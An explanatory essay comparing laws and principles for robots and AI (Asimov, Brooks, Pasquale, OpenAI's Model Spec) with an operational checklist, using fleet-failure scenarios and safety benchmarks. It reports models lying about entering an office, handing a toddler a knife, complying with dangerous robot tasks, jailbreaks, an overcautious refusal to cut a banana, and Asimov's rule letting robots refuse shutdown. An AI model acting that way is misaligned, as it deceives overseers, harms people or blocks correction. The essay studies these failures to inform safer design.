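Boden and colleagues gave practical reasons for abandoning Asimov's laws, such as that no robot can know every way a person might come to harm. Their main objection was that the laws treat robots as people, when the law should apply to the people who design and use robots. They also decided against letting owners build in "self-defence", so a robot should never carry a weapon to protect itself. They suggested a register, like the one for cars, to identify the person responsible for a robot.

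Andra Keay, who runs a robotics industry association, proposed similar principles in Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023), along with ways to apply them, including a robot registry, independent review boards and ombudspeople. Keay has surveyed most of the published lists of principles and thinks most accomplish nothing because they ignore who would be responsible and how to make progress.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale also wrote for the people who build robots, but focused more on robots' effects on society. In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from a 2020 book, he proposes that robots and AI should complement professionals instead of replacing them, should not pass themselves off as human, and should not intensify arms races. They should also always indicate who created, controls and owns them. If a system can change through experience, its creator should build in limits on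 those changes and a record of what influenced them. Anyone who disables the limits would become responsible for what the system does.

In 2024 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, based on almost five decades in the field. The first law is that a robot must be able to do what its appearance suggests it can. The second is that robots sharing a space with people must not take away those people's ability to act, especially when the robots fail. The third is that a technique needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each further nine (99.99%, then 99.999%).

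To illustrate the point about people's ability to act, Brooks describes driverless cars that blocked junctions or stopped on top of fire hoses. Firefighters could not move the cars or communicate with them, whereas they could have shouted at a human driver.

### How the rules compare with a design checklist

The next two tables compare these rules with the refund company's fifteen questions.

| Rules | Addressed to | Unit | Can anyone test compliance? | What settles conflicts |
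|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, 1942 | The robot | One robot | Tests can reveal a breach but never rule one out | A fixed ranking |
| Murphy and Woods, 2009 | People who deploy and design robots | Robots and the people working with them | Partly, for example by timing handovers | Self-protection gives way to the other two laws |
| EPSRC principles, 2010 | Designers, makers and users | A product | Partly, through safety tests and a register | Existing law, case by case |
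| Pasquale, 2020 | Builders, with lawmakers in mind | A profession or society | Easily for ownership, hardly for arms races | No ranking |
| Brooks, 2024 | Companies that sell robots | A product among people | Yes for reliability, with enough trials | No ranking |
| Fifteen questions | The team running the system | Every copy, and the staff | Yes, by drills, samples and seeded errors | No ranking |

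| Rules | Automation | Visibility | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | No limit | Nothing | People give orders, which a robot must refuse if obeying would cause harm |
| Murphy and Woods | Enough for a robot to protect itself | Recorders | Smooth handover, and responses that fit people's roles |
| EPSRC principles | Nothing on how much | That it is a machine, and who is responsible | Off-switches, as an example |
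| Pasquale | Assist professionals | Creator, controller and owner | Limits on how a system may change |
| Brooks | Only what works reliably | An honest appearance | People can still do their work when a robot fails |
| Fifteen questions | A level for each function | Alerts, logs, samples and explanations | Approve, override, stop and undo |

Brooks's reliability figure is the easiest of the older rules to test. As with the audit samples, about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure would support a claim of 99.9% reliability. But a system that reliable could still fail 1,000 times a day if it takes a million actions a day, and by Brooks's estimate the company would need another ten years to reduce that to 100. Until then, the company needs ways to find and repair failures, which the checklist covers in more detail.

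Brooks also thinks that if a customer ever feels the need to press a robot's stop button, its makers have failed. Making a household robot that customers never need to stop is a good aim, but it shouldn't discourage a company from practising emergency stops. Staff who see pressing the button as an admission of failure may wait too long to do it.

### A fleet that stops to ask for help

Suppose 800 driverless cars reach dark traffic lights at about the same time, a simplified version of Waymo's trouble in the San Francisco blackout. Each car stops and asks remote staff whether it may cross. With 20 employees each taking 30 seconds per answer, the last car waits 20 minutes, and an ambulance is stuck behind some of the stopped cars.

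Asimov's First Law covers the harm that waiting can cause, which a rule like "when in doubt, stop" would miss. If stopped cars block an ambulance, the patient inside may die. But a car three streets away has no information about the ambulance, and a car that does have it might hit someone if it moves. The law forbids both harms but gives the car no way to compare a likely delay with an unlikely crash.

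The Second Law doesn't settle whom to obey if the company has told its cars to wait and a police officer waves them on, because both orders come from people. The Third Law doesn't help, since a stationary car is reasonably safe. An inspection of any one car would find it cautious, obedient and undamaged. The fault lies in the ratio of cars to staff and in an instruction that all the cars share, and Asimov's laws don't cover either. The Zeroth Law doesn't help because it covers humanity as a whole, and a blocked city is somewhere between one person and all of humanity.

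Murphy and Woods's laws reveal more by identifying three faults, each with someone responsible who can fix it. The laws treat the remote staff as part of the system, so the company is at fault for sending out 800 cars with only 20 people to answer them. Cars that ignore the police officer aren't responding as the officer's role warrants. A car that waits indefinitely for an answer has handed over control badly, so it should have enough autonomy to pull over by itself.

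However, these laws don't specify how many staff the company needs. It would need 200 to answer every request within two minutes, so it would probably do better to eliminate most of the requests. The company might also believe its handovers are smooth, because a test with one car would get an answer in 30 seconds. The checklist's surge test would reveal the 20-minute wait before the blackout, provided many cars sent requests at once during the test.

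### What the older rules have that a checklist can lack

The fifteen questions also have gaps. A robotaxi company could answer all of them well without deciding whether clearing the road for an ambulance matters more than getting passengers to their destinations. Whoever is on duty would then have to decide during an emergency. A written order of priorities would help: avoid hitting people, keep out of the way of emergency services, follow police directions, finish the ride, protect the car. The company could test it by giving five employees the same ten difficult cases and seeing whether they reach the same decisions.

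Asimov also put preventing harm to people first, whereas the exposure formula measures everything in the same unit. If a company prices a serious injury at $1 million and saves $1.2 million by reducing supervision ($2 on each of 600,000 rides), the formula favours the reduction even if it causes one extra injury. The company may still have to accept some risk, but it should make that decision openly rather than leave it to the formula. The exposure inventory partly addresses this problem by treating rare irreversible harm separately.

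The third gap is harm through inaction. The formula counts only wrong actions, so an agent that has stopped has zero exposure. But a refund agent that normally handles ten claims a minute leaves 28,800 customers waiting if it is off for two days, and some of them may need the money for rent. The company should add delayed and missed actions to its inventory, with an estimate of who suffers and how soon.

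A strict ranking also has drawbacks, because the smallest risk of injury outweighs any benefit lower down the list. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot surgeon that refuses a life-saving operation because cutting someone injures them. A duty to minimise harm would allow the operation, but the robot would then have to estimate and compare harms. Pasquale asks whether the First Law permits driverless cars, which could prevent many thousands of deaths but might put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work.

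Building the duty to prevent harm into the machine is also dangerous. Under Asimov's ranking, a robot must refuse an order to shut down if it expects someone to get hurt as a result. If the robot is mistaken, its refusal could make the mistake much worse. Designers should consider harm through inaction when they choose the safe state, but the machine shouldn't be able to block a stop.

### Robot constitutions

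In 2009, roboticists explained that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English, and nobody knew how to program a robot in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind place a list of plain-language rules, which they call a constitution, before each request to the model that controls a robot. One rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

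AI models wrote most of these rules. Starting with ordinary photographs of homes and offices, the models added a danger, such as a small child next to the robot, then proposed good and bad instructions and a rule to prevent the bad ones. Other programs merged thousands of rules into shorter lists. To amend a rule, a model invented a situation in which the rule would go wrong, then rewrote the rule to cover it. People can review and edit the resulting rules, which is an advantage over values hidden inside a model.

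The team also built a benchmark called ASIMOV from the same kinds of images, US hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The model had to decide whether an instruction was undesirable or, if it had a constitution, whether the instruction broke the rules. The researchers compared its answers with people's. In a second version of the test, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution. This showed how much guidance came from the written rules and how much from the model's own sense of right and wrong. The results below are for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

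| Constitution | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 rules based on science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules based on images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Under normal conditions, even the best constitution improved agreement by only about four percentage points, and one answer in eight still differed from people's. The model without a constitution was also at a disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question. The researchers compared 339 constitutions, so the best one's score probably includes some luck. The rules made a much larger difference when the model's own values were unreliable. A model's idea of what is good affects how it interprets "do what is best for people" much more than how it interprets "do not leave the fenced area".

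Longer constitutions generally did better, but the best one was about 298,000 characters long, which is too long for most people to check and slows the robot down. The list of 32 rules was about 1/24 as long and did almost as well. Amending a constitution didn't always help. After ten rounds of amendments, the average score for Asimov's laws across the two tests fell from 75.1% to 67.7%.

In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile objects. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that interpreting rules takes common sense and that no constitution can cover every case. They also warn that a constitution is not enough if the robot can't trust its cameras. For example, a rule against bombs won't stop a robot without cameras from delivering a bomb that it has been told is a cake.

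### Newer tests and worse results on robots

Google DeepMind's second version of the benchmark added video and the physical limits of particular robots. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues found that models identified danger better in text than in images or video and had trouble keeping to a particular robot's physical limits. Models small enough to respond quickly usually did worse, which matters because a robot may have only a moment to react.

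The company added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. In November it released another, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which measures how well models resist attempts to trick them into dangerous actions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these attempts.

That is a strong result, but one attack in 200 still succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attack that works on one robot may also work on every other robot running the same model. For safety functions that operate continuously, industrial safety standards instead measure dangerous failures per hour. Even the lowest level in IEC 61508 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. A benchmark percentage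 can't be converted directly into failures per hour, because the hourly rate also depends on how often dangerous situations arise.

Other tests of recent models have had much worse results. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, in which researchers gave three models control of real two-armed robots and asked them to perform five dangerous tasks. The models explicitly refused only 22 times in 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 but not Gemini 4 Argon, so the results don't contradict Google's. Models that didn't refuse also didn't necessarily complete the task.

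Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, even though it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these figures don't estimate how often such failures would happen in a home. They show that a model can answer correctly about a rule and then break it because it has misunderstood its surroundings, much as Asimov's robots served poison without knowing it.

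### The Model Spec

OpenAI's rules for its models have moved away from detailed instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises them around five values, so that models can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what each value means:

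| Value | What it asks of a model |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it |
| Harm minimisation | Respect firm safety limits and consider foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, does and is unsure of |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act |
| Care | Consider the people affected, follow relevant norms and do reliable work |

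The Spec settles conflicts between instructions according to who gave them. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within what developers allow. This chain of command fills the gap in Asimov's Second Law, which doesn't distinguish between one person's orders and another's. It is closer to Murphy and Woods's idea that a robot's response should depend on people's roles.

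Conflicts between values are harder to settle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values often conflict. He also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers that teach little about difficult cases. If a customer asks a refund agent to cancel an order that is a present for someone else, faithfulness and care may support different responses. The Spec lets a model raise concerns and help a user reconsider, but the model may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually want as the user's decision.

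The update also requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that something is wrong with them or with the oversight. They must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work to another agent. The Spec's shutdown rule differs from Asimov's Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself.

OpenAI moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level, which nobody can override, to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he notes an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. A company whose agents can delete files or move money should set its own limits on side effects rather than rely on either view.

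The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they don't always follow it. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters.

### Why good rule-following still needs outside limits

A model that follows its rules well can still misread a scene, be manipulated by an attack or lack a fact it needs. Limits outside the model still work in these cases because they don't depend on its understanding. Robot designers already combine rules for the model with outside limits. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before acting, with separate low-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions.

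Robots also need outside limits because someone has to decide what each robot is permitted to do and enforce that decision. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, argues that passing ASIMOV-Agentic shows how a model behaves under test conditions but doesn't determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A robot that is safe in a warehouse may still need to be kept out of a hospital's medicine store.

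But limits only work on things their designers could specify and sensors can measure. A cap on force can stop a robot arm from crushing a hand, but it can't distinguish a cook asking for a knife from a toddler asking for one. Serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, an example from Sermanet and colleagues, involves no unusual speed, force or location. A model given information about the allergy can refuse, explain why and offer something else. Similarly, a cap on refunds can limit the total loss, while a model may detect that a $40 claim contradicts the customer's own message.

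Suppose 10,000 household robots each receive 50 instructions a day, and one instruction in 10,000 is dangerous. That makes 50 dangerous instructions a day. Limits that stop 60% of them would let 20 through, and a model that refuses 90% would let five through. Together they would let two through, if the limits also stopped 60% of the instructions the model missed. If a bad update made the model accept everything, the limits would still keep the number at 20. Many of those 20 would probably be like the peanut example, so the company would still need to notice the fault quickly and be able to stop every robot.
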